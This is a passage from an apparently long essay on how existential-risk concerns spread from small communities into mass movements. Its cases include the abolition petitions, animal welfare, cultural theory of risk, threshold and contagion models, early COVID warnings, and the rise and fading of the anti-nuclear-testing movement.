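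Winning may also affect whether people keep caring about a cause. Koopmans and Duyvendak compared attitudes to nuclear power in 1978 and 1987. In France, which built slightly more nuclear capacity than it had planned, a 2-point majority against nuclear power became a 3-point majority in favour. In Denmark, which built none, a 3-point majority in favour became a 49-point majority against. They argue that people stopped seeing nuclear power as a problem where they had no hope of stopping it. Italy fits this argument less well, because it had the largest swing against nuclear power but its last plants closed only after voters had turned against them in a referendum in November 1987. Success and public support probably strengthen each other, which puts a cause at a disadvantage if it cannot show its supporters any success.

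### A checklist

These theories suggest six things to look for in a cause. Walsh's work points to identifiable victims and a culprit. The idea of a frame adds a stable demand, one that campaigners can repeat for years and an authority could grant. (The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks AI safety lacks one.) A movement also needs visible progress to keep supporters when attention fades, and ordinary members need something useful to do. The cause should also fit an identity that people already have, so that existing organisations can bring in their members as a group.

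The scores below compare extinction in the abstract with a polluting plant. A feature gets 0 if it is missing, 1 if it is partly there and 2 if it is clearly there.

| Feature | Extinction in the abstract | A local polluting plant |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | 0: everyone in general, and mostly people not yet born | 2: the families downstream |
| A culprit | 0: it depends on the danger | 2: the company that owns the pipe |
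| A stable demand | 0: "reduce the risk" does not name an action | 2: clean the waste or close |
| Visible progress | 0: a safe year looks the same as a lucky one | 2: the water tests improve |
| A role for ordinary members | 1: they can give money and write letters | 2: they can take samples and fill the council chamber |
| Fit with an existing identity | 1: parents or believers may care, but so may anyone | 1: neighbours unite, unless they work at the plant |
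| **Total out of 12** | **2** | **11** |

The equal weights are arbitrary, and someone else could reasonably change a few of the scores by a point. A high total also does not guarantee a large protest. *Critical Mechanisms for Critical Masses* (2011) examined 21 American counties that faced proposals for radioactive waste sites between 1986 and 1993. Activists there organised more than 900 collective acts of opposition, but the number varied greatly between counties even though they faced the same kind of threat.

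Movements whose beneficiaries could not campaign for themselves are a harder test. If such movements have grown large, the fact that extinction has no living, organised victims may be less of an obstacle than it seems.

### Abolition, from a committee to a mass petition

In 1783, a group of 273 Quakers petitioned the British Parliament to end the slave trade, with no immediate result. Four years later, twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London. By the end of 1787, more than 10,000 people in Manchester, about a fifth of the town, had signed a petition against the trade. Parliament received about 100 such petitions in 1788. In 1792 it received 519, with about 390,000 signatures.

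The Quakers already had meetings across the country, money, printers and a habit of writing to one another, so the committee did not have to build a network from nothing. Other religious groups later provided networks on a larger scale. McAdam, McCarthy and Zald's *Social Movements* lists abolition among the many mass movements that grew out of churches.

Several of the committee's members wanted to end slavery itself, but they campaigned against the trade because Parliament could ban it with one law and without seizing anyone's existing property. Thomas Clarkson, the committee's travelling investigator, covered about 35,000 miles in seven years collecting testimony and equipment such as shackles. He also gathered evidence that the trade killed large numbers of British sailors, so the movement could point to victims at home too. The committee printed thousands of copies of a plan of the slave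 ship *Brookes*, showing hundreds of people packed side by side below deck. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published his autobiography in 1789 and toured the country with it.

Most ordinary people had no vote, but they could sign a petition. They could also stop buying sugar grown by enslaved people, and Clarkson estimated that about 300,000 did. Many local committees did not let women sign, but women often ran the household budget and so could lead the boycott.

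Then attention faded, much as Downs would have expected. The House of Commons voted in 1792 to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords stalled. War with revolutionary France began the next year and made popular agitation look disloyal. The London committee did not meet from 1797 to 1804. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 without a petition campaign on the scale of 1792. Large campaigns returned in 1814 and 1833, when more than 1.3 million people signed petitions against slavery in the latter year. Parliament then voted to free most enslaved people in the empire and paid their owners £20 million in compensation.

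The slave trade might have scored 3 or 4 on the checklist in 1783, but would have scored about 11 by 1792. In 1783 the victims were far away and mostly out of sight, the traders were respectable, and an ordinary person who disliked the trade had nothing obvious to do about it. The trade itself hardly changed over those nine years, and campaigners produced most of the improvement in its score. A low score therefore indicates how much work remains, but doesn't by itself show that a cause is hopeless.

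Extinction risk shares some of what helped the abolitionists. It has committed early groups with money, and churches, unions or professional bodies could take it up. Campaigners against a particular danger can also pick a narrow demand. But extinction risk lacks a continuing harm, and human extinction would leave no survivors to interview. During the slave trade, a new ship sailed every few days, which gave Clarkson fresh witnesses and let everyone tell whether the law had worked.

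### Animals cannot sign petitions

Enslaved people could write, testify and rebel, which animals cannot do deliberately. Slave revolts in the Caribbean affected the debate in London. McAdam and colleagues give animal rights as an example of a movement whose staff and funding come entirely from conscience constituents. Yet it is one of the oldest movements still active. Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and two years later a small group founded the society that became the RSPCA. The group included William Wilberforce, who led the abolition campaign in the Commons.

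The animal welfare movement has had mixed results over two centuries. Many countries punish cruelty to pets and working animals, and in 2018 about 63 percent of California's voters backed minimum space requirements for hens, calves and breeding pigs. But the world slaughters more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, and only around one American in twenty is a vegetarian. The movement has done best when its demands fell on other people, such as cruel cart drivers, or cost shoppers only a little. It has done much worse against eating meat, which most people enjoy several times a week.

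This suggests that a lack of beneficiaries who can campaign is a smaller obstacle than I would have guessed, and that the number of people who benefit from whatever causes the harm is a bigger one. An extinction risk from a few military laboratories might be easier to campaign against than an equally large risk from a product that a billion people use.

### What campaigners can change

Some of extinction's low scores come from the subject itself. An extinction would leave no witnesses, and people cannot see a catastrophe that was prevented. Campaigners cannot remove these obstacles by changing their message, but they can count other things instead of averted catastrophes, such as inspected laboratories or dismantled weapons.

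The other scores depend on the danger and the moment. If a laboratory were making a germ that could kill everyone, and an early version escaped and made 200 people ill in the next town, the cause would have victims, a culprit and a demand, and would score perhaps 9 instead of 2. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* applies similar reasoning to AI. It advises people who want to influence policy after a visible but limited accident to start influencing media coverage before the accident happens. The German reaction to Chernobyl supports much the same advice.

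The higher score has a drawback, however. Most of the townspeople would join because of the 200 who fell ill, and they could reasonably stop campaigning when the laboratory closed. If another laboratory then opened 1,000 miles away to make the same germ, the risk of extinction would return to its previous level, but the new laboratory's neighbours would not be ill and so would lack the reason most of the townspeople had for joining.

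## Why do small communities raise these risks first?

A few of the townspeople would probably campaign against the second laboratory, even though it had made nobody ill. Mary Douglas, a British anthropologist, and Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, thought that small volunteer groups like theirs focus on enormous dangers partly because this keeps members from leaving.

### A complacent centre and an alarmed border

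Nobody can worry about everything, so Douglas and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Culture* (1982), asked how societies choose their worries. One people in Zaire suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites, but the dangers they singled out were barrenness, bronchitis and lightning. In fourteenth-century Europe, dirty water was a constant danger, but it became a political issue only when people found someone to blame and accused Jews of poisoning the wells. Tansey and O'Riordan retell this case in *Cultural theory and risk* (1999), a review of the research that followed the book.

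Douglas and Wildavsky asked why Americans felt more at risk in the 1960s and 1970s, when they were living longer than ever. They divided American society into a centre of government bureaucracies and businesses, which expect the future to resemble the past, and a border of voluntary groups that distrust both government and business. The Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal damaged trust in the centre, and border groups multiplied.

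A voluntary group has trouble staying together because it can't pay or punish its members, and anyone can leave. Nobody has the authority to assign roles, so the group tends to treat all its members as equals, which leaves no one to settle quarrels. A shared outside enemy gives people a reason to stay. A local danger, such as a factory, may do this for a while, but the group can lose its purpose when the factory closes. A global and irreversible danger lasts much longer, and it makes compromise look like betrayal. Douglas and Wildavsky wrote, "Global issues, not local ones, will best serve their purpose." Environmental groups could warn that nature would punish the wicked, as religious sects had warned that God would.

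Their best example is a split in the Sierra Club, an old American conservation society. The club grew quickly under an energetic leader, David Brower, and long-standing members feared that growth would ruin it. They won a vote, and Brower left to found Friends of the Earth, which was officially egalitarian and campaigned against pollution. The Sierra Club, which had a firmer hierarchy, kept organising hikes and protecting wilderness.

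### What if the danger is real?

The philosopher Ian Hacking reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in September 1982. He admired its central question but thought the evidence thin, and called the book a rich collection of anecdotes attached to "a scanty and ill-tested theoretical map".

Hacking also thought the book played down the dangers themselves. The Hima, cattle herders in Uganda, believed that someone who drank milk too soon after eating vegetables would make the cows sick. The rule helped keep them apart from neighbouring farmers but had no medical basis, whereas industrial pollutants often do make people ill. Douglas had taught for years in London, not far from an island in the Thames that handled liquefied natural gas. A 1978 British government report put the chance of an accident there killing more than 1,500 people at 1 in 1,000 a year, or about 3 percent over 30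 years. Hacking thought it didn't take sociology to explain why that was frightening.

The theory also doesn't explain why a particular fear surges in a particular year, because volunteers always need a reason to stay together. Protest against nuclear weapons had just revived in the United States after a long lull, and Hacking thought the new arms race explained the revival better.

Douglas and Wildavsky concluded that society needs adaptable central institutions that can recover from surprises. Hacking replied that this did not follow from their analysis. If new technologies keep creating dangers nobody has met before, Douglas and Wildavsky could just as well have concluded that we need "endlessly proliferating border sects" to bring those dangers to our attention before they destroy us.

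The appeal of Hacking's alternative depends on the cost of listening to warnings. Suppose 1,000 small groups each warn of a different disaster, and only one of the disasters is real and would cost $10 billion. Investigating every warning at $1 million each would cost $1 billion, which is worth spending if it prevents the disaster. Taking precautions against all 1,000 at $100 million each would cost $100 billion, ten times the damage they would prevent. A society can therefore benefit from having many alarmed groups even if it acts on few of their demands, provided that someone competent checks the warnings.

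Later researchers tested the theory mostly with questionnaires. They sorted people into outlooks such as egalitarian, individualist and hierarchical, and checked whether each type feared the risks the theory predicted it would. The results were weak. In a study by Claire Marris and colleagues, the highest correlation between an outlook and people's ratings of risks was 0.34, so outlook accounted for at most about 12 percent of the variation. Only 14 percent of the sample fitted one type unambiguously. Tansey and O'Riordan reply that the surveys measured the wrong thing, because the theory is about social settings and the same person may argue like an egalitarian at a protest and like a hierarchist at work. That defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute. They also concede that researchers had applied the theory to only a limited number of cases.

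In 2012, the law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues found a clearer pattern among 1,540 Americans. Egalitarians with a communal outlook rated climate change as much more dangerous than hierarchical individualists did, and the gap was widest among people who knew the most science. But this study, too, measured individuals' values. A direct test of Douglas and Wildavsky's mechanism would examine whether egalitarian organisations take up global dangers more often than hierarchical ones of similar age and purpose.

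The communities that raised existential risks do not look much like the sects in the book. The physicists who warned about the atomic bomb had helped the US government build it, and the astronomers who warned about asteroids mostly worked at universities and space agencies. Transhumanists wanted more technology. They also largely dropped their fear of "grey goo", a swarm of self-copying machines that would consume the living world. That would be surprising if the fear had mainly served to hold them together, although their worry about AI could have done that instead.

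### Who would we expect to speak first?

Several other explanations are available, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Who should warn first | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Large dangers hold volunteers together | Egalitarian groups that distrust business and government | Early warnings from well-paid insiders |
| Specialists know more | Experts in the relevant field | Outsiders who organise before the experts do |
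| Some people can afford odd beliefs | People with secure jobs, anonymity or little reputation to lose | Early warnings from people who risk their careers |
| Unusual moral views | People who care strongly about strangers and future generations | Early campaigners with ordinary moral views |
| Wealthy patrons | Groups with a rich backer | Groups that formed before the money arrived |
| Determined individuals | Someone with strong convictions and an organisation to work through | Many unconnected people starting at once |

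The political scientist Peter Haas developed the best-known account of how specialists influence governments. In *Introduction*, which opened a journal issue on the subject, Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project. Officials who are uncertain turn to these experts. For example, a government that hears of a threat to the ozone layer can't work out its interests without asking someone who understands the chemistry. If the experts get jobs in ministries and international bodies, their influence can last.

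The experts do not have to agree about everything. Adler (1992) found that the American arms-control community was several factions with common rivals, yet its ideas were the starting point for the US–Soviet agreement to limit missile defences. Haas adds that the distribution of power between states still strongly affects whether governments do what the experts want.

Technical knowledge explains well why physicists and astronomers were the first to warn of the risks they studied. At the start of the Second World War, perhaps 100 or 200 physicists understood nuclear fission in detail, so a well-founded warning about an atomic bomb could hardly have come from anyone else. Technical knowledge explains the AI case less well, because several of the people who organised earliest had no standing in the field. Haas's definition of an epistemic community requires recognised expertise, so his theory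 is mainly about whom governments consult once they are worried.

The outsiders may have had less to lose. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, expected tenured teachers to be readier to strike than untenured ones because their jobs are more secure. The same may be true of voicing alarming opinions. A student or an anonymous blogger can speculate about human extinction with little risk, while a junior minister might be ridiculed. Someone who already plans to have their body frozen after death, as some transhumanists do, risks little more by adopting another strange belief.

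This explanation is plausible, but little direct evidence supports it. If it is right, it also makes such groups harder to trust, because people who lose little by holding odd beliefs can more easily voice false warnings as well as true ones.

Moral views matter too, since advocates of reducing existential risk are far more likely than the public to think extinction uniquely bad. The psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues measured two traits that might lead someone to such a cause. One was expansive altruism, a willingness to make sacrifices for people distant in space or time. The other was a focus on effectiveness, a willingness to do whatever helps most, even if another choice feels better. The two traits were weakly related, and only a small minority of Americans scored high on both. If that minority were 5 percent of adults, it would include about 13 million people, while the communities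 that first organised around existential risk had at most a few thousand members. So even if unusual moral views rule out most of the population, they may not explain why nearly all of the remaining millions stayed away.

Funding probably explains the growth of these communities better than their origins. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique by two researchers who worked in the field, Cremer and Kemp (2021) added up grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation created by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By December 2021 it had given more than $37 million to projects on global catastrophic risks, $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $196 million to work on potential risks from AI, some of it unrelated to existential risk. Bostrom's first paper on existential risks appeared in 2002, years before this money. But funding can let people work full time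 on something they would otherwise have done in their spare time, and it can keep a group going long enough for historians to notice it, so some groups that seem to have raised a danger first may only have been the first with enough money to continue.

Political scientists also study norm entrepreneurs, people who try to change what others consider acceptable. Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman, was so affected by the battle of Solferino in 1859 that he helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues then had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. Dunant was not a doctor and had little to gain, but he acted on his conviction through the organisation he helped build.

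The spread of women's suffrage suggests that early and late adopters often have different reasons. Twenty countries gave women the vote in the 82 years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, a landmark in the American campaign for women's rights, and about 48 more did so in the next 20 years. Before 1930, no country acted without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but many governments later copied other countries without such pressure. This explanation has the same weakness as the history of forgotten warnings, because we usually identify the entrepreneurs after they have succeeded.

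None of these explanations works for every danger. Knowledge seems to matter most when only specialists can see the problem, and having little to lose by dissenting seems to matter most when specialists would find the problem embarrassing to discuss. Both help explain who speaks first, but not why so few people join them.

### One missing person

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. One of them will start a riot alone. Another will join after seeing one rioter, another after seeing two, and so on up to a person who will join only after the other 99 have. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, then the third, and soon all 100 are rioting.

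If the person who needed to see one rioter instead needs to see two, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people. This change raises the average number of rioters that people need to see only from 49.5 to 49.51, but it shrinks the riot from 100 people to one. Granovetter noted that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a deranged troublemaker.

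A community may therefore be small even though many outsiders are close to joining it. Suppose seven biologists publish a warning about a dangerous experiment. Hundreds of their colleagues might privately agree, but each may be waiting for one or two more people to sign first. Someone who counted only the signatures would conclude that the profession was unconcerned.

Real people don't follow their thresholds as exactly as the people in Granovetter's model do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) gave each person some chance of joining too early, or of failing to join when expected. In one version of their model, a person who normally waits for two rioters has about a 45 percent chance of joining when there is only one. Granovetter's second crowd has two such people, so there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one of them joins at the next step.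 With a little randomness, cascades become less sensitive to one missing person, and they can start in groups where nobody is willing to go first. Macy and Evtushenko suggest this may help explain surprises such as the Arab Spring.

Who knows whom also matters. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) distinguished simple contagions, which one contact can pass on, from complex contagions, which require contact with at least two sources. Repeated contact with the same source isn't enough. A football score is a simple contagion. Joining a risky or controversial movement is usually complex, partly because people want to see that their effort won't be wasted and that others find the movement respectable. A surprising claim is also more believable when it comes from several people.

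Suppose people take up a strange cause only after two of their friends have. A thousand supporters scattered one to a town would recruit nobody, because nobody would be friends with two of them. But if two supporters belonged to a club of 30 in which everyone was friends, the other 28 could all take up the cause. This is a good reason to expect unfamiliar ideas to grow first in small, close communities. It also helps explain why they don't spread further. A trade unionist with one friend in the club will hear the argument but won't take up the cause, because that takes two friends, and the unionist's colleagues will have no friends who support it.

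A complex contagion needs a wide bridge to spread from one community to another, which is Centola and Macy's term for several overlapping ties between the two. News can travel through a single acquaintance, but for a new behaviour to spread, Damon Centola told Undark, "we need more than awareness". In the five steps of uptake, people can become aware of an existential risk through one contact, but they may need several before they join an organised demand.

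Wide bridges need not be local. *Complex contagions* (2022) notes that large networks of peers on sites like Facebook can provide the same reinforcement over long distances, and a busy mailing list presumably can too. Distant acquaintances may also be more useful than Centola and Macy thought. According to *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018), they speed up a behaviour's spread if people sometimes adopt it with less reinforcement than they normally need.

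Which pattern applies may depend on how demanding the new behaviour is. In *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies*, Lorenzetti, Szekely and colleagues (2026) simulated people who either copy their neighbours or weigh the advantages of a new norm. Undemanding norms in tolerant societies could spread through single contacts, while demanding norms in conformist societies needed reinforcement from several peers. Even an advantageous norm could fail if its first adopters had too few connections. These are all models, and nobody built them to study warnings about extinction, but they fit the idea that such warnings start where people risk little by holding odd beliefs.

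The same process can spread mistakes. If 28 people in the club each hear a warning from several friends, the warning will seem well supported, even if every friend got it from the same blog post. An availability cascade could start this way among people who all think they have checked the claim. Outsiders should therefore ask how many members reached the conclusion independently, which may be far fewer than the number who believe it.

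### Do small groups see further?

People who think small communities have unusual foresight often point to the first weeks of COVID-19. On 27 January 2020, when China had reported about 100 deaths, Matthew Barnett argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the outbreak might become a global catastrophe. At the end of February, the rationalist blogger Jacob Falkovich published "Seeing the Smoke", an essay urging people to prepare.

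The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Three quarters of those who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when two actors sat beside them and ignored it. Falkovich thought people were slow to prepare for the virus because they were afraid of looking odd. Like most of Granovetter's crowd, they were waiting for someone else to act first.

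Barnett was ahead of most politicians and of the US stock market, which did not peak until 19 February. But specialists were earlier still. Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues on 30 December 2019, and ProMED, an email service run by infectious-disease experts, sent an alert the same day. Taiwan began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency three days after Barnett's post. Falkovich's essay came just after a senior official at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told Americans to expect the virus to spread in their country and to prepare for severe disruption.

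Technical knowledge explains these dates better than any special foresight among outsiders. The online communities were good at believing the specialists sooner than most people did and acting on that belief. This skill could save many lives in a pandemic, but it depends on having specialists to believe, so it is a weaker guide to dangers on which the specialists disagree or have no experience.

One correct warning is also weak evidence of good judgement, because a group that panics about every outbreak would have warned about COVID-19 too. Suppose a careful group warns about 90 percent of outbreaks that become pandemics and 10 percent of those that fizzle out, while an alarmist group warns about 90 percent of both. A warning about COVID-19 would not help us tell which group we were dealing with. Silence about an outbreak that fizzled out would be much more informative, because the careful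 group is nine times as likely to have stayed silent. What a community's members wrote about SARS, swine flu, Ebola and Zika is therefore a better guide to whether to trust it.

Other early warnings mixed insight with serious mistakes. Before the First World War, Jan Bloch, a Polish banker, wrote six volumes about what a great European war would be like. He correctly foresaw trenches, stalemate and enormous casualties. But he also thought states could not organise or feed such large armies, and he concluded that the war would never happen.

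Alfred Korzybski, a Polish nobleman who came out of the First World War with lifelong injuries, tried to prevent another war. In *Manhood of Humanity* (1921), he argued that physical science grows geometrically while law and government grow arithmetically. If both start at 1, and science doubles each generation while institutions gain 1, after five generations science is at 32 and institutions are at 6. Korzybski thought the strain would build until societies caught up through war or revolution. Neither quantity has an obvious unit of measurement, so the numbers aren't evidence for his claim, but many people who worry about technology today would recognise his concern.

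Korzybski's remedy was General Semantics, a training in how language misleads people, which he hoped would help social progress keep pace with science. He had a memorable slogan, "the map is not the territory", and admirers among academics and science-fiction writers. The Second World War still began 18 years after his first book. His movement dwindled in the decades after his death in 1950, although rationalists later took up some of its spirit.

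Korzybski was right that Europe was in danger of another terrible war, and General Semantics faded for reasons other than the danger passing. It had little to offer a government that wanted to avoid war in the following year, and there is no good evidence that its training made any country more peaceful. A small community can see a danger clearly and still be wrong about what to do, so a broad movement can take up the warning without adopting the remedy.

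### Who gets to define the danger?

Even a community with a good record might describe a danger in a way that most people would reject. Cremer and Kemp make this objection to the study of existential risk, arguing that the field's most influential approach rests on three uncommon beliefs: that humans should explore becoming something more than human, that a future with more happy beings is better, and that effects on the distant future can outweigh the needs of people alive now.

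In one survey, only 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent were men. Most existential-risk researchers worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of their funding came from a few very rich people.

These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. If humanity lived fairly and sustainably for another billion years but made no major technological progress, many people would call that a triumph. Under Bostrom's definition, it would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

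These beliefs can also affect which remedies people favor. Someone who thinks humanity must reach technological maturity has a reason to resist banning a dangerous technology, since a permanent ban could itself be a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp criticize leading writers for recommending research into safe AI instead of a delay or halt to AI development.

One reply is that scholars only explore ideas and leave the decisions to governments. Cremer and Kemp answer that these scholars were deliberately gaining influence. By 2021 the UN Secretary-General had mentioned existential risks in a major report, and the British prime minister had cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote a well-known book on the subject.

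A better reply is that hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, so a group that warns of an asteroid isn't imposing its values on the rest of us. Cremer and Kemp largely accept this. They want researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are best, so that people with very different values can use the results. If researchers did this, the objection would be much weaker against warnings of extinction, but it would still apply to existential risks that people could survive, such as permanent stagnation.

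An unusual view can be right. The Quakers who petitioned Parliament against the slave trade in 1783 did not represent British opinion. Cremer and Kemp agree that popularity doesn't make a moral view correct. But they argue that because nobody knows which moral view is correct, letting a narrow group choose which risks everyone should take is dangerous.

A single poll of the public would not easily settle the matter, because a one-line reminder about the future changed many people's answers in Schubert and colleagues' experiments. This is one reason to prefer what Cremer and Kemp call deliberative practices, in which ordinary people have time to hear and discuss arguments.

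Some of the critique is also out of date. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, one of the donor-funded organisations Cremer and Kemp had listed, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. At least part of the community was evidently willing to slow a technology down, though a small group still chose the demand.

The objection is most persuasive when the remedy would restrict everyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considered whether preventing catastrophe might one day require constant surveillance of the whole population, if a single person could build a weapon that could destroy civilisation. A biologist may be best able to judge how easily someone could make such a weapon, but that expertise does not qualify anyone to decide how much privacy other people should give up, or how much they should fear a government that can watch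 them all.

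## How did fear of nuclear war become a mass movement, and why did it fade?

The first people to organise against the atomic bomb were helping to build it. In June 1945, seven scientists on the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that produced the bomb, sent the Secretary of War the *Franck Report* (1945). They claimed no authority on national or international policy, but wrote that their work had made them "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of mankind did not know about.

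### Seven men in Chicago

James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, chaired the group. Eugene Rabinowitch, a chemist, drafted *The Franck Report* after intense meetings at the University of Chicago. He later credited Franck and the physicist Leo Szilard with the report's best-known argument, that the United States should not drop the bomb on Japan without warning. The group suggested first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

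They were worse at predicting public opinion. They were sure that Americans would support every attempt to make it impossible to use the weapons once the public learned what they could do. In a Gallup poll that August, 85 percent approved of the bombing of Japan.

Scientists elsewhere on the project knew as much physics, so knowledge alone does not explain why the warning came from Chicago. According to CERN Courier, the Chicago laboratory had solved most of its main problems, so people there had time to talk about the future. Richard Feynman, who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, later admitted that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) adds that many of the Chicago scientists were immigrants who knew how closely science and politics could mix. They also risked losing their security clearances and careers.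 The report made the project's managers so angry that they inked out sentences in every copy.

This case only weakly supports the claim that small communities come first, because no church or union could have warned about a secret weapon. It also suggests that early warnings do not always make us safer. Szilard and Albert Einstein had written to President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, and scientists urged America to build one mainly because they feared Germany would, though Germany never came close.

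### From ruined cities to the end of the species

Within four months of Hiroshima, the Chicago group had founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to educate the public. Many of its members also helped set up a federation in Washington to lobby politicians. In 1947 the *Bulletin* put the Doomsday Clock on its cover, set to seven minutes to midnight. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, was married to a Manhattan Project scientist. After the Soviet test of 1949, the editor moved the clock to three minutes to midnight. It reached two minutes in 1953, after both the United States and the Soviet Union had exploded hydrogen bombs.

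By then many other people were alarmed. The historian Lawrence Wittner (2026) recalls in *Where has all the disarmament gone?* that the *Chicago Tribune* predicted a barren world with survivors hiding in caves, and that Albert Camus wrote of "collective suicide". The public knew of the danger within days, but mass protest took about another decade to develop.

Meanwhile the danger had grown. The Chicago scientists had feared the sudden destruction of every major American city. Hydrogen bombs could be hundreds of times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and they spread radioactive particles over enormous areas. Einstein, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and nine others signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, published in July 1955, to warn that a war with such bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". Two years later Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat started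 the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could talk. Beard and Bronson credit Pugwash with vital background work for the arms treaties of 1963, 1968 and 1972. Pugwash resembled the expert networks Haas described and did not need a mass following.

People in Japan had already organised on a mass scale before the manifesto appeared. In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test landed on a Japanese fishing boat about 85 miles away. The crew fell ill and one man died. Fish were contaminated, and shoppers stopped buying tuna. In response, women in a Tokyo ward helped start a petition against hydrogen bombs, and by August 1955 it had more than 30 million signatures, from about a third of the population. Communist parties had run an even larger petition in 1950, but governments in the Soviet bloc organised much of the signing, so the Japanese campaign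 is better evidence of what ordinary people cared about.

### Strontium in the milk

Americans soon had a similar worry about milk. Nuclear explosions in the open air produce strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats much like calcium. It falls on grass, cows eat the grass, children drink the milk, and some of the strontium ends up in their bones and teeth. Boyer (1984) describes a full-blown scare in *From Activism to Apathy*, a history of American attitudes to the bomb. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, strontium-90 turned up in wheat and milk in 1959, and scientists such as Linus Pauling warned of leukaemia and bone cancer.

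From 1958, a citizens' committee in St. Louis asked parents to send their children's baby teeth to a laboratory. It collected about 300,000 over the next 12 years. Children born in 1963 had roughly 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. This gave parents a measurable reason to object to the arms race without having to imagine a war, although it did not prove that any particular child would fall ill.

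Campaigners turned this worry into organisations. In the United States, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, announced itself in November 1957 with a large newspaper advertisement. A later one showed Benjamin Spock, a widely trusted baby doctor, frowning at a small girl under the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried". Women Strike for Peace began in Washington in 1961 and quickly brought out 50,000 women in 60 cities, many of them with placards about milk. In Britain, Russell helped found the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) in 1958. At their height, its marches between London and the weapons research centre at Aldermaston drew as many as 150,000 people, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*. In spring 1962, an estimated 200,000 people joined 44 Easter marches in 13 countries.

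The demand to stop nuclear testing would have scored about 11 out of 12 on the earlier checklist, like the polluting plant. Testing had visible victims, only a few governments were to blame, and anyone with the right instruments could check whether it had stopped. Parents could mail in their children's baby teeth for study as well as march. By late 1959, 77 percent of Americans wanted to continue the temporary halt to testing then in force.

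Americans feared nuclear war itself as well as contaminated milk. In 1959, 64 percent named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. They thought a war might start soon and kill them. Extinction ranks much lower in recent surveys. The film *On the Beach*, in which the last people alive wait in Australia for the radiation to arrive, drew large audiences that winter. President Eisenhower's civil defence director told the cabinet the film was "very harmful" because it left people feeling hopeless. Benford later found a similar problem among activists who dwelt on the severity of the threat. A campaign against nuclear tests gave frightened people a goal they could achieve.

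### Why the fear faded after 1963

The movement won much of what it wanted. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In America, the movement collapsed very quickly. The Student Peace Union had attracted hundreds of delegates to its earlier conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. The share of Americans who named war as the most urgent problem fell from 64 percent in 1959 to 16 percent in 1965.

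The weapons still existed. The United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before, and some of the bombs were 50 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. As in the example of the second laboratory, the tests were no longer poisoning people, but the larger danger of nuclear war remained.

A popular explanation at the time was psychic numbing, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's term for deadening one's feelings about a horror too great to face. Boyer thought this could not be the whole answer. People had been facing the same horror in 1961, when they marched. The military and its contractors had been influential then too. A constant cause cannot explain a sudden change, so Boyer looked for things that had changed and proposed five reasons:

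- The treaty, and the easing of relations with the Soviet Union, made the risk seem smaller.
- Tests had moved underground, out of sight of the television cameras, and the danger felt less immediate.
- Officials promised a golden age of cheap nuclear electricity, and this brighter image of the atom partly displaced the darker one.
- Nuclear strategy became a subject for a closed circle of experts, who assured the public that the weapons existed only to deter attack.
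- The Vietnam War and the student radicals of the New Left drew away activists.

The dates suggest that the treaty and the end of visible testing explain the sudden drop much better than the other three reasons do. The Student Peace Union disbanded almost a year before the major escalation in Vietnam, the boom in nuclear power began only in the mid-1960s, and the Defense Secretary's best-known speech on deterrence came in 1967. Those three reasons help explain why concern stayed low for more than a decade.

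The Vietnam War then drew away most of the attention that nuclear war still received. In a 1969 poll that let Americans name up to three leading national problems, 63 percent named Vietnam and 2 percent named nuclear war. In July 1966, SANE's board put disarmament ninth on its agenda, after items about Vietnam and related matters. Three years later, SANE dropped "Nuclear" from its name. Radical students who went to organise in poor neighbourhoods found that residents cared much more about garbage collection than about the arms race. The students had also come to believe that the technocrats in Washington, whom they otherwise distrusted, were rational enough to avoid a nuclear war.

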